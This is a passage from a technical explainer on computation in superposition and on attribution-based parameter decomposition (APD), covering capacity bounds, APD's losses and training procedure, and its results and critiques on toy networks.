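At $D/d=500$, superposition would hold 1,000 circuits, compared with 500 if each circuit had its own neurons. In the running example from the previous section, where $D/d$ is 100, it would hold only 40 instead of 100. In the wide example, with 100,000 neurons and circuits of width 10, it would hold 400,000 instead of 10,000.

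The value 0.004 is a rule of thumb read from plots of conditional rotations, and other circuits will have other constants. The limit comes from the runaway process, so it depends on the margin in the on-signal, the number of copies and the depth of the circuits. The predicted noise is still small at 0.004, where the formula gives an added error of about 0.06 per layer. Even with 557 circuits, the added error is only about 0.09.

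More copies would help, since they make each false signal smaller. The researcher expects that sufficiently large networks with enough copies can avoid the runaway. But counting pairs of neurons, as in the previous section, limits the number of copies, $S$, to about $D/(d\sqrt{T})$. At $T(d/D)^2=0.004$ this is about 16 copies, however wide the network is. The test used six, so there is some room for improvement at this density.

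### Running one circuit at a time without noise

Gibson doubts that noisy constructions are a good way to study the problem. Neural networks can greatly magnify small changes in their inputs, so guarantees that hold for all circuits have very poor constant factors. Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) describes the block-structured alternative, which has no intermediate noise but can run only one circuit at a time.

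The construction divides a layer's $D$ neurons into $D/d$ blocks of $d$ neurons. Each circuit corresponds to an ordered pair of blocks $(i,j)$, so there are $(D/d)^2$ circuits. The input for a circuit has the circuit's vector $x$ in block $i$ and zeros in the other blocks. Extra neurons hold two one-hot labels, one for $i$ and one for $j$.

The weights connect block $i$ to every block in the next layer, so $x$ arrives everywhere at once. But the label for $j$ sends a huge negative bias to every block except $j$, and the ReLUs set all those blocks to exactly zero. The label for $i$ supplies the circuit's own bias. Block $j$ then contains

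$$\text{ReLU}(W_{ij}\,x+b_{ij}),$$

which is one layer of the chosen circuit. The next layer sends the result back from $j$ to $i$ in the same way with a new set of weights, and the computation bounces between the two blocks until it is finished. Loading and unloading take two extra layers.

Every $d\times d$ piece of the large weight matrix belongs to exactly one circuit, so the construction uses most of the weights. For ten-layer circuits of width 8 in a very wide network, a simple parameter count limits the number of circuits to about 35% more than $(D/d)^2$. The gap comes from the label neurons and the two extra layers.

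Gibson tested a similar network with 16,384 random circuits of width 8. It had 1,280 neurons, 1,024 for the blocks and 256 for the labels. Only 160 circuits would fit side by side in a network that wide, so it held about a hundred times as many. A later refinement replaces one of the labels with a binary code and should reduce the network's width to 1,159.

The test covered a single layer, which Gibson considers sufficient because the output has the same format as the input and can go straight into another layer. This reasoning is sound for a construction without errors, but the test did not cover the loading and unloading steps.

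The method fails when two circuits run at once. If $(i,j)$ and $(k,l)$ are both active, blocks $j$ and $l$ are both open. Block $j$ then receives $W_{ij}x$ plus an error term, the other circuit's vector multiplied by $W_{kj}$, which belongs to an inactive circuit. The error can be as large as the signal, and averaging does not reduce it. The network also does not have to compute which circuit to run, because the input includes the labels.

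In the comments, one participant raised a more basic problem with the setup, which lets the designer choose how each circuit's input enters the network. The designer could encode the circuit's weights in that input. The network would then need only a general-purpose emulator to run any circuit, and it would seem to hold far more circuits than its own weights could store, even though the information was in the input encoding. Another participant agreed that this counted against the setup and suggested considering only circuits that are very deep relative to the network's width.

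### Rounding the noise away

If every value is either 0 or 1, the network can also remove noise by rounding after each step. Adler and Shavit use this to compute many logical ANDs in superposition with more than one input on.

One hand-built network stores each input by adding it to a small random set of neurons, and reads it back by averaging those neurons' activations. If two inputs are on, the readings for all the others are small, on the order of $1/\log m$ for $m$ inputs. ReLUs can then push everything below one half to 0 and everything near 1 to exactly 1. The next step therefore starts without errors, so the network can chain as many steps as needed.

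The ANDs use two kinds of wiring. An input that takes part in few ANDs connects to a separate set of neurons for each AND. The AND's other input connects to the same set, and the neurons stay off unless both inputs are on. An input that takes part in many ANDs would need too many sets, so it gets one reusable set, as in the pairwise-AND layer of the previous section.

For $m$ ANDs, and ignoring constant factors, Adler and Shavit prove the following limits:

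| | Least that any such network needs | What their construction uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | $\sqrt{m\log m}$ | $\sqrt{m}\,\log m$ |
| Parameters | $m\log m$ | $m\log^2 m$ |

The lower bounds assume a fixed number of bits per parameter, and the bound on neurons also assumes square weight matrices. If the constants are set to one and the logarithms are natural, a million ANDs need at least 3,700 neurons. The construction uses about 14,000, compared with a million if each AND had its own neuron.

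The lower bounds remain even when a network is allowed to make mistakes, because sufficiently different tasks still need different parameters. If a network may be wrong on up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, with $\epsilon$ below one half, then two tasks served by the same parameters can disagree on at most a fraction $2\epsilon$ of inputs. Tasks that disagree more often must have different parameters, and there are enough such tasks to require about $m\log m$ bits. The same lower bound holds for a network that rearranges $m$ features without doing any logic on them.

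*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a different design, which alternates layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the two designs and attributes the higher capacity of Adler and Shavit's to rounding after every stage. With $n$ neurons per layer, the capacity of their design grows almost as fast as $n^2$, while the other has only been proved to reach about $n^{3/2}$. For 1,000 neurons, that is roughly a million compared with 32,000, before logarithmic factors.

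Extra layers for error correction could also have extended the rotations, but they could correct only the on-signals, which have two permitted values. The rotated vectors can point in any direction, so they can't be rounded unless the designer restricts the angles. Even with rounding, the resources needed grow quickly with the number of inputs that are on together. Adler and Shavit's construction needs an additional factor of about $v\,2^v\log m$ for $v$ such inputs, and $v\,2^v$ is 10,240 for ten inputs.

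### Networks of realistic size

The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 3,072 neurons in each MLP. Under the 0.004 rule, such a layer could hold about 2,400 circuits that are four neurons wide in superposition, compared with 768 side by side. For circuits ten neurons wide, the numbers are about 380 and 307. Beyond a width of 12 neurons, superposition offers no advantage.

These figures assume one active circuit. The noise in the theory depends on $zT$, where $z$ is the number of active circuits, so the break-even ratio should rise at least in proportion to $z$. With ten active circuits, the ratio would be at least 2,500, and a layer of 3,072 neurons would benefit only if the circuits were about one neuron wide. The quadratic formula is therefore of little use for general-purpose circuits with several layers in networks of this size, though it may be right for much wider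 networks.

Better designs could move the break-even point considerably. *Challenge* (2026) measures how far hand-built weights can fall short of trained ones on one task, memorising random labels for pairs of tokens with a one-layer MLP. The number of facts stored with 90% accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in both kinds of network, but the trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many. When the researchers set only the input weights by hand and trained the output weights, the gap shrank to about 3.5 times. AI agents soon found hand-coded weights that perform about as well as the trained ones, although not necessarily by the same method.

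If the rotations could improve by a similar factor of ten, superposition would break even at a ratio of about 25 instead of 250. Nothing yet shows that they could, and a one-layer lookup has none of the returning noise that ruined the later rotations. Shi and colleagues also find no guarantee in the literature that gradient training reaches the known hand-built constructions.

Language models store a great many facts, which seems hard to reconcile with such a tight limit on circuits. The researchers who ran the rotations test suggest two speculative explanations. Circuits that look up facts may be shallow, so errors build up over fewer layers. Many lookups may also share neurons. For example, if all facts whose answer is "Paris" used the same neurons, those lookups would count as one circuit.

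Bushnaq also reported very early results from decomposing the weights of GPT-2 Small. Layers rarely seemed to have as many rank-one circuit pieces as neurons, let alone the square of that number. If that holds up, the number of components a decomposition has to find in such a model is much closer to its neuron count than to its weight count.

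## How attribution-based parameter decomposition works

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) finds a network's components by training them. It starts with $C$ random vectors, each with one entry for every weight in the target network, and adjusts them until they add up to the network's weights and only a few of them matter on any one input. The target network stays fixed. Braun and colleagues published APD in January 2025. They prioritized conceptual progress over efficiency and applied the method only to toy networks.

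### Faithful, minimal and simple

Braun and colleagues want components that are faithful, minimal and simple. Components are faithful if they add up to the target network's weights. They are minimal if as few as possible are needed on each input to reproduce the network's output. They are simple if each uses little computational machinery, which Braun and colleagues measure by the ranks of the component's matrices.

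These aims only work together. One component containing the whole network is faithful and minimal, but as complicated as the network itself. Splitting the network into single neurons gives faithful and fairly simple components, but too many are active at once.

Minimality and simplicity come from reducing the description length introduced earlier, which has one term for the number of active components (minimality) and another for their ranks (simplicity). Neither term depends on the target network's weights, so the shortest description might be of a different network that gives the same outputs. The faithfulness condition is added to ensure that the description is of the target network.

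The argument for the rank term has a weakness. In the comments on Apollo Research's post about the method, a reader asked why a component of rank two should need two numbers to record its strength, when APD computes only one attribution per component. If one number were enough, description length would justify minimality but not a preference for low rank. One of the method's authors replied that the scheme records each rank-one piece separately, but agreed that this was unsatisfying, because someone who only wants to know which components to run doesn't need the separate numbers. Simplicity may be better seen as an extra preference than as a consequence of minimizing description length.

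The penalty also depends only on how many components are active on each input, not on how many there are in total. Filan asked whether APD might therefore use components 1, 3 and 5 on one input and 2, 4 and 6 on another, even if the network uses the same mechanisms for both. Sharkey answered that training averages over many inputs, which should favour shared components. Faithfulness is another reason to expect sharing, because two copies of a mechanism add up to twice its weights, and any component that cancelled the surplus would itself affect the output on those inputs.

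### The three losses

Training requires quantities that change smoothly with the components, but counts and ranks change in jumps. APD therefore replaces the ideal objective with three losses.

The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the target's $N$ weights and the sum of the components:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac{1}{N}\Big\lVert\theta-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_c\Big\rVert^2 .$$

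For the minimality loss, APD selects a few components for each input $x$. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if it selects component $c$ and 0 otherwise. The selected components add up to a new set of weights, $\kappa(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)P_c$. If $f(x\,|\,\theta)$ is the network's output with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x)=D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta),\,f(x\,|\,\kappa(x))\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. It can be the squared error, or the KL divergence for a language model. This loss does not count active components. The researcher fixes their average number in advance, and training makes that number sufficient.

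The simplicity loss uses singular values, which are the strengths of the rank-one parts that singular value decomposition produces. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero. Literal rank jumps between whole numbers, and as Filan noted, the slightest noise gives every matrix full rank. APD instead raises each singular value to a power $p$ and adds up the results:

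$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{selected}}\ \sum_{l}\ \sum_{m}\big(\sigma^{(m)}_{c,l}\big)^{p},$$

where $\sigma^{(m)}_{c,l}$ is singular value number $m$ of component $c$'s piece of weight matrix $l$. The sum over $m$ is a power of what mathematicians call the Schatten-$p$ norm. As $p$ approaches zero, it approaches the rank. Braun and colleagues mostly used $p=0.9$. At that setting a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 costs 2, while a rank-one matrix of the same overall size, with the single singular value $\sqrt2$, costs only 1.37.

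Unlike rank, this penalty also falls when a component just gets smaller. Braun and colleagues suspect that some components in their toy networks came out slightly too small because of the resulting trade-off with the minimality loss.

Computing singular values for every matrix of every component at each step would be slow, so APD stores each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces $u_m v_m^\top$ and uses the product of the lengths of $u_m$ and $v_m$ in place of the singular value. Training then pushes the pieces towards the true singular vectors.

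The full loss is the faithfulness loss, plus $\beta$ times the minimality loss, plus $\alpha$ times the simplicity loss. The researcher chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

### One training step

Each step of training goes as follows.

1. Run the target network on a batch of inputs and record its outputs.
2. For each number in the output, compute the gradient with respect to all the weights.
3. Use these gradients to calculate the attribution of every component on every input.
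4. Rank all the pairs of a component and an input by attribution, and keep the highest. A batch of $B$ inputs has $kB$ places, where $k$ is the average number of active components per input.
5. For each input, add up the selected components and run the network again with only those weights. Braun and colleagues call this the sparse forward pass.
6. Calculate the three losses and adjust the components to reduce them.

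The attribution in step 3 is

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(g_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^{2}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of outputs and $g_o(x)$ is the gradient of output $o$ with respect to all the weights. The dot product $g_o(x)\cdot P_c$ estimates how much output $o$ would change if one removed component $c$. Squaring keeps a rise in one output from cancelling a fall in another.

The pentagon network shows how a training step separates two mechanisms. Suppose that, partway through training, component A contains 60% of the third feature's mechanism and 40% of the first feature's, while component B contains the other 40% of the third. The input has only the third feature, at full strength. The complete mechanism would have an attribution of 0.89, so A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.36. If only one component is selected for this input, it is A. Running A alone gives a third output of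 0.05, while the target network's is 0.69, so the minimality loss increases A's share of the third mechanism.

If that share rises to 70%, A and B together contain 110% of the mechanism. The faithfulness loss depends only on the sum, so it reduces both components' shares equally. On inputs like this one, only A's share gets pushed back up, and B gradually loses its share. The simplicity loss also gradually shrinks A's piece of the first mechanism, because that piece adds to the penalty and does nothing for this input. Sharkey described the same dynamic to Filan, saying that when two components share a mechanism, one usually has a slightly higher attribution, and the update strengthens that one.

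The gradients in step 2 require a separate backward pass for each output. This is manageable with 100 outputs, but a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands. Braun and colleagues suggest that random sampling might reduce the number of passes to one.

They also tried a version without a fixed number of places, which penalised each attribution raised to a power of at most one. It worked less well in early tests, though they did not know why, and they did not explore this version thoroughly.

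### Hidden activations and biases

Under the strict definition given earlier, a component is unneeded only if it and any combination of the other unneeded components can be removed, wholly or partly. The sparse pass tests only one combination, with every unselected component fully removed. The attributions add some protection because APD calculates each one separately. Two large components whose effects cancel can therefore both score highly, even though neither matters when both are present.

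Since the attributions are imperfect, APD could still learn components that reach the right output by a different computation. For some networks, Braun and colleagues therefore add a loss that trains hidden activations in the sparse pass to match the target's. This also helps train deeper networks, because the components can learn to match the target layer by layer. But matching every hidden value would also reproduce the noise from inactive circuits. In their one-layer and two-layer toy MLPs, the researchers match activations after the ReLU, where, according to the theory, much of this noise should be gone.

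APD treats all biases as one extra component that is active on every input, rather than decomposing them. In the pentagon network, strictly speaking, the third feature's mechanism should include the third bias. APD could decompose biases too by treating them as an additional column of each weight matrix, but Braun and colleagues left this for later.

### Gradients as a substitute for ablation

Gradient attributions can be far off even in the pentagon network. With only the third feature present, the gradient predicts that removing the third mechanism would lower the third output by 2, but the output would fall by only 0.69, to zero. The two matrices share their weights, so the signal passes through this mechanism twice, and halving the mechanism removes three quarters of the signal. The ReLU then stops the output from going below zero. The error is harmless here because APD uses attributions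 only to rank mechanisms, and the other four score zero.

The ranking can also be wrong in language models. Attribution patching, for example, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a part's activations with those from another prompt. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared these estimates with the measured effects and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2$ = 0.27). The estimates were typically about twice the measured effects.

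Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two situations in which gradients miss important parts. One is the saturated attention head described earlier. In the other, a part affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. A small error in estimating one effect can then make the estimated total many times too small. Attribution patching still did better than every other fast method they tested. They recommend using it as a filter, then testing the highest-ranked parts directly. APD has no such test, and if it ranks an important component too low to be selected, the minimality loss trains the selected components to make up for its absence.

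Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the part in question. The curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the part's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so corrections based on the part alone cannot work. Adding a second-order term for the whole network takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. Applying the correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on a model with eight billion parameters. In the pentagon example, one such term changes the estimate from 2 to 1, closer to the true value of 0.69.

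None of these studies removed parameter components. A component can change weights in several layers at once, so its attributions could be less accurate than those for a single head or neuron.

In the discussion of Apollo Research's post, one of the authors said that they had earlier tried ablating components one at a time and noticed little difference. Most of those trials used a small hand-coded network. Sharkey blamed gradient attributions for their trouble with this kind of network, which is hard to reconcile with the results of the trials. Ablating one component at a time also misses pairs of components that can each substitute for the other. The authors agreed that gradients would probably not be enough for larger models. They considered integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path between two settings, but preferred learned masks, which stochastic parameter decomposition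 later used.

### A fixed number of places

In a real network, nobody knows in advance how many components an input needs. Selecting components across a batch helps because some inputs can then use more components than others. In the toy networks that compute 100 functions, each of the 100 input features is present 1% of the time. About 37% of inputs have no features, 37% have one, and 26% have more. A rule that selected exactly one component for every input would be wrong for almost two thirds of inputs.

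The total for the batch is still fixed, and neither a low nor a high value of $k$ works well. With $k=1$, the average number of features per input, around half of all batches contain more features than places, which encourages APD to put two functions into one component. Braun and colleagues chose $k=1.28$ so that this would almost never happen. A batch of 2,048 inputs then has 2,621 places for about 2,048 features. APD filled the surplus by spreading some functions over several components, so those functions were computed poorly when only one component could run.

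Restricting each component to rank one in every matrix largely solved the problem in the two-layer network. A rank-one component cannot hold two complete functions, so a low $k$ no longer risks combining them in one component. Most of the splitting disappeared even at $k=1.28$.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) later concluded in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that a badly chosen $k$ had also led APD to split one output matrix into 100 components when it should have been one. This failure is more serious because the researchers had originally accepted that decomposition as correct, which shows that a wrong $k$ can produce a plausible answer even in a toy network.

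### Memory

Each component has as many entries as the target network has weights. A thousand components for the 67-million-weight language model discussed earlier would have 67 billion entries in total. In the worst case, the number of components would grow in proportion to the number of weights $N$, so the memory needed would grow as $N^2$. Some components also become inactive on every input during training, so APD has to start with spares. To find 100 mechanisms, Braun and colleagues used 130 components in one network and 200 in another.

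They replied that a practical version would not need full-sized components, since the packing theory favours ones that have low rank or occupy few layers. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix in that model takes 3,840 numbers to store, while the full matrix takes about 2.4 million. Apollo Research proposed finding rank-one pieces first and then grouping them. Another option is to decompose the model one layer at a time.

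Braun and colleagues also argued that sparse autoencoders might need as much compute as APD, since a full account of a network would require one for every layer, plus the connections between them, and nobody knows how large each should be. This claim was hard to judge because researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on large language models, while they had only tested APD on toy models.

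### Tuning

APD needed extensive tuning, and the settings differed between toy networks. The table lists the weights on the three losses, the power $p$, and the average number of active components $k$.

| Toy network | Faithfulness | Minimality | Simplicity | $p$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions (the pentagon) | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 1 |
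| 100 functions, one layer of 50 neurons | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 100 functions, two layers of 25 neurons | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 4 hand-coded functions | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |

Braun and colleagues did not test these differences systematically, but they expect that more uniform settings would give similar results. In their experience, the weights on the losses mattered a good deal, $k$ somewhat less, and the learning rate, batch size and $p$ made little difference. Knowing the data is not enough to choose $k$. In the network with 40 features, two are present on average, but $k$ was set to allow one component per input.

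Sharkey told Filan that they had found $k$ by searching for values that produced the known mechanisms. This is reasonable for checking whether APD can find the right answer, but the toy experiments therefore do not show how to recognise a good decomposition when the answer is unknown. Filan suggested that the minimum description length principle should choose such settings by itself. Sharkey replied that one first has to decide how much error to tolerate and how to measure simplicity on a continuous scale. He expected the principle to give a range of best trade-offs rather than a single optimum.

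Braun and colleagues had fewer problems with larger toy models, so they hoped that larger networks would be easier to decompose. They thought the small models were unstable because of heavy interference in a space with very few dimensions. But in the 2025 paper on stochastic decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that APD worked only in a very narrow range of settings and struggled with a deeper toy network of three MLP layers.

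### Why layers still matter

The simplicity loss still depends on the division into layers. Rank is a property of a single matrix, so the total rank depends on how the architecture divides a computation into matrices.

Two mechanisms can compute the same function but have different total ranks. For example, a mechanism might read one feature, pass it through ten neurons and write the result in one direction. If all ten neurons are in the same MLP, the mechanism uses a rank-one piece of the input matrix and a rank-one piece of the output matrix, so its total rank is 2. If five of the neurons are in the next MLP instead, it uses a rank-one piece of each of four matrices, so its total rank is 4.

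Braun and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They think APD can still find components that span several layers, as it did in the two-layer toy network, but may have more difficulty doing so. In the hand-coded network, some weights ended up in the wrong component, possibly because the penalty discourages a component from having only a few weights in a layer. To fix this, they would need a measure of simplicity that stays the same when a computation moves between layers. They speculate that a variant of the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely a network's weights can vary without affecting its performance, might work. Sharkey told Filan that they were not committed to rank as the definition of simplicity.

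### A definition of "feature"

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" but have struggled to define it. If any function of the input counts, then "cat or car" is as much a feature as "cat". Requiring features to be interpretable excludes concepts that people do not yet have. A third definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Braun and colleagues find this somewhat circular because it explains what is in one network by what is in another, and it may not fit multidimensional features.

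Braun and colleagues propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. A network with separate mechanisms for cats and for cars has a "cat" feature and a "car" feature. It has a "cat or car" feature only if it also has a mechanism dedicated to that combination. The definition does not require anyone to understand the property. A mechanism could also have several dimensions, although they left testing this to later work. They argue that the definition avoids feature splitting because extra components would have to fit into the same total weights.

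Mechanisms are still distinct from features under this proposal. A mechanism is a step in the network's algorithm, and some steps do not correspond to any feature. If a network rotates its activations the same way on every input, the rotation is a mechanism, but no particular property of the input activates it.

Braun and colleagues hope that this view will also explain why sparse autoencoders find related features in similar directions. For example, the latent for Einstein points in a similar direction to latents related to physics and to Germany. They attribute this to later layers applying the same physics-related mechanisms to all activations along the shared direction. Sharkey conceded to Filan that this may only replace one puzzle with another, since the mechanisms might have an unexplained geometry of their own.

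Changing $k$ or the weight on simplicity can change which mechanisms APD finds, and therefore which features the definition identifies. The results also depend on the choice of inputs. Filan compared the problem to taking a car apart. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is moving, so APD might treat them as one component. Sharkey agreed that separating two mechanisms requires inputs on which one is active without the other. Some networks may have no such inputs. In networks trained on modular addition, for example, every mechanism might be active all the time. APD would then return the whole network as a single component, which Sharkey was willing to accept.

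## What attribution-based decomposition recovered in toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. Their three main tests used trained networks. One stores more features than it has dimensions, another seems to compute more functions than it has neurons, and a third spreads those functions over two layers. Apollo Research wrote in its own summary that APD could largely decompose all three, though only after a lot of tuning and with some mixing of mechanisms. The second and third tests are now somewhat weaker evidence, because the network behind them turned out to work differently than expected.

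### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon network is the smallest version of the toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. It computes

$$\hat{x}=\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the five arrows, and $b$ is the bias. The network is trained to reproduce its input. Each feature is absent 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. About 77% of inputs are therefore empty, 20% contain one feature, and 2% contain more than one.

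The five rank-one matrices $w_c e_c^\top$ described earlier, one for each arrow, meet all of APD's criteria, so Braun and colleagues treat them as the network's true mechanisms.

Singular value decomposition can return only two parts here, and the pair isn't unique. In a perfect pentagon both parts have the same strength, so any two perpendicular axes in the plane are equally valid. With horizontal and vertical axes, one part holds the horizontal extent of every arrow and the other holds the vertical extent. An arrow at 144 degrees goes −0.81 across and 0.59 up, so the network needs both parts to represent its feature, as it does for any arrow that doesn't lie on an axis. The two parts are faithful and simple, but almost every input that contains a feature uses both.

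Braun and colleagues scored APD's output by matching each column of $W$ to the component whose corresponding column was closest in direction. They then averaged, across columns, the cosine of the angle between the matched columns, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, and the ratio of their lengths. They did the same for a larger network that represents 40 features in ten dimensions.

| Network | Mean cosine similarity | Mean ratio of lengths |
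|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of less than four degrees, so the directions are nearly exact. The vectors are about 11% too short in the small network and 7% in the larger one. Since the components still add up to $W$, the missing part of each vector must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference is the cause. When features overlap, the target network's outputs contain some noise, and the minimality loss is lower when the selected components reproduce it. Each component may therefore pick up small amounts of other features' mechanisms.

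For the small network, the better evidence that APD separated the arrows is a plot in which each component corresponds to a single arrow. The two scores alone are not enough, because a single component equal to the whole of $W$ would match every column perfectly and score 1 on both.

The small network was also the harder one to decompose. APD worked there only after Braun and colleagues calculated attributions with gradients taken from the sum of the components instead of from the target network. This change did not help in other networks. Sharkey told Filan that the 40-feature version was easier but still pretty hard to get right. With poorly chosen settings, APD sometimes missed a few features or learned nothing useful.

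A successful decomposition of the weights also yields the directions that activation-based methods are meant to find. Component $c$ reads input feature $c$ and writes along $w_c$, so the five components define five directions in a two-dimensional space. Braun and colleagues expect that components in other networks will similarly read directions in which the activations vary and write directions that affect the output. Nothing in APD favors building a component around a direction that has no activity or no later effect.

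### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The second network has to compute as well as store. It has 100 inputs, each present 1% of the time with a random value between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$, the correct output is

$$y_i = x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i),$$

which doubles a positive input and leaves a negative one unchanged.

A fixed random matrix $E$ assigns each input its own unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. One MLP with 50 neurons reads the stream and adds its result back, and $E^\top$ maps the stream to the 100 outputs. The stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLP only has to compute the ReLUs, but it has half as many neurons as ReLUs.

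The obvious solution is to give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network did better than this baseline, and it seemed to do so by sharing neurons. Braun and colleagues measured how much neuron $n$ contributes to function $i$ by multiplying how strongly the neuron reads input $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$:

$$(W_{\text{in}}E)_{n,i}\,\cdot\,(E^\top W_{\text{out}})_{i,n} .$$

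Each function was computed by several neurons, which also contributed to other functions. The network performed about equally well on all 100 functions, but computed none of them accurately. For example, when input 42 was 1, the corresponding output was about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the squared-error loss, because a larger MLP output would also have increased the errors elsewhere.

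They called this behaviour compressed computation rather than the established term, computation in superposition, because they suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should. Their experiments to test this were inconclusive.

APD had to split the MLP's two weight matrices into 100 components, one per function, and started with 130. For each input, Braun and colleagues found a component that used the same neurons as the target network in similar proportions. They did not expect an exact match, because the target's contribution scores include interference from other functions, which a good component should leave out.

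The components were again somewhat too small, mainly because of the surplus places described earlier. When APD could use only one component, the functions it reproduced worst tended to be those it normally spread over several.

### Removing half the components

Braun and colleagues tested whether the network can do without the other components, since similar contribution scores do not establish this. They removed a random half of the components and ran the network again. In one set of runs they always kept the components for the inputs that were present, and in the other they always removed those components.

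They first tried this with input 42 alone, using 10,000 random removals. Removing half of the components changed the output only slightly if component 42 was kept, but greatly if it was removed too. They then repeated the test on inputs drawn from the training distribution, measuring error against the target network's outputs. On average, removing unrelated components raised the error only a little, while removing the relevant ones raised it a lot.

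Both sets of errors had two humps because some components mix two functions. Suppose the component for function 42 also contains part of function 7. On an input with only feature 7, component 42 counts as unrelated, so it is removed in about half the runs. The error is high in those runs, because part of function 7 is missing, and low in the rest. When the relevant component is removed, the error is smaller in runs that keep component 42, because it still supplies part of function 7.

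This test is stricter than the sparse pass in training, which removes every unselected component at once. It is also the main evidence that the mechanisms in this network add up in the way that parameter decomposition assumes. But because the removals were sampled at random, the test could easily have missed a rare combination that breaks the network. It also removed components completely, whereas the strict definition requires partial removals to be harmless too.

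### The same functions over two layers

Braun and colleagues then split the 50 neurons evenly between two MLPs and trained the network on the same task. Starting from 200 components, APD again found ones that matched individual functions, and these used neurons in both layers. A method that decomposes one layer at a time would have returned the two halves of each function separately.

The results had more flaws than those of the one-layer network. More components contained two functions, and some functions were still spread over several components. The half-removal test gave similar results to before.

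This network is a fair test of whether APD can recognise a mechanism spread over two layers, but a weaker test of whether it can follow a computation through successive steps. Both MLPs add their results to the same residual stream, so each can compute part of a ReLU directly from the original input. The task doesn't require the second layer to use the first layer's output.

### Representations or mechanisms

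Filan objected more broadly that APD is supposed to find mechanisms, but in these experiments the expected answer always follows from the list of inputs, with one component for each feature or function. Networks could also have mechanisms that do not correspond to any one feature, or need several mechanisms to handle a single feature. Sharkey shared the concern and said that networks of this kind were the easiest to build with a known answer.

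He suggested a better test, which inserts a rotation between the two matrices of the toy model of superposition. Every input that contains a feature would use the whole rotation, so APD should return one component for each feature and a separate one for the rotation. Sharkey thought the team had tried this at some point but could not recall a result. In their 2025 paper on stochastic decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues later used a similar network with an identity matrix in the middle and reported that APD was unmanageably difficult to apply to it.

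A hand-coded network in the appendix of Braun and colleagues' paper comes closer to testing computation. Its inputs are a number between 0 and 5 and four switches, each on 5% of the time. Each switch turns on a different curve made from a sine and a cosine, and the network outputs the sum of the curves that are on. Each curve is approximated with straight segments by its own ten neurons, usually split between two layers. No neuron contributes to more than one curve, so the network has no superposition, and a perfect decomposition would just sort the neurons into four groups.

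APD found approximately the right groups. With only the selected components running, the network reproduced all four curves almost perfectly. But some components had weights where the target network has none, and others lacked output weights they should have had. A correct output therefore did not guarantee a correct division of the weights, even in a network with no shared neurons. Braun and colleagues describe this as a cherry-picked example from many runs, and small changes in the settings could lead to very different results.

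### Where the compressed network's advantage came from

The doubt about compressed computation became more serious in June 2025, when four researchers, including APD paper co-author Stefan Heimersheim, posted *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* on LessWrong. They examined the fixed embedding matrix $E$, which earlier work had treated as a harmless way of giving each input a direction.

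The network's output is

$$\hat{y}=E^\top E\,x+E^\top W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}E\,x),$$

and the correct answer is $x+\text{ReLU}(x)$. If the 100 directions in $E$ were exactly perpendicular, $E^\top E$ would be the identity matrix $I$, and the first term would be exactly $x$. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, by about 0.03 on average. The residual stream therefore adds a little of every input to every output, and the MLP can reduce its loss by correcting this. Its real target is

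$$\text{ReLU}(x)+Mx, \qquad M=I-E^\top E .$$

The researchers call $M$ the mixing matrix. They confirmed the derivation by training an MLP without a residual stream directly on this target, which gave the same results. They could then change $M$ while keeping the rest of the task fixed.

When a function's input is present, a network that ignores the function makes an average squared error of 1/6 on it, since half the inputs are negative and their ReLU is zero. The baseline, a network that ignores 50 of 100 functions, therefore has an average error of 0.083. The kind of network Braun and colleagues used reached about 0.06, which had looked like evidence that it was computing more than 50 functions.

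*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that this advantage disappears when $M$ is zero. On sparse inputs, a network trained on the clean task did no better than the baseline. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the typical entry size $\sigma$ grew to about 0.03, then rose.

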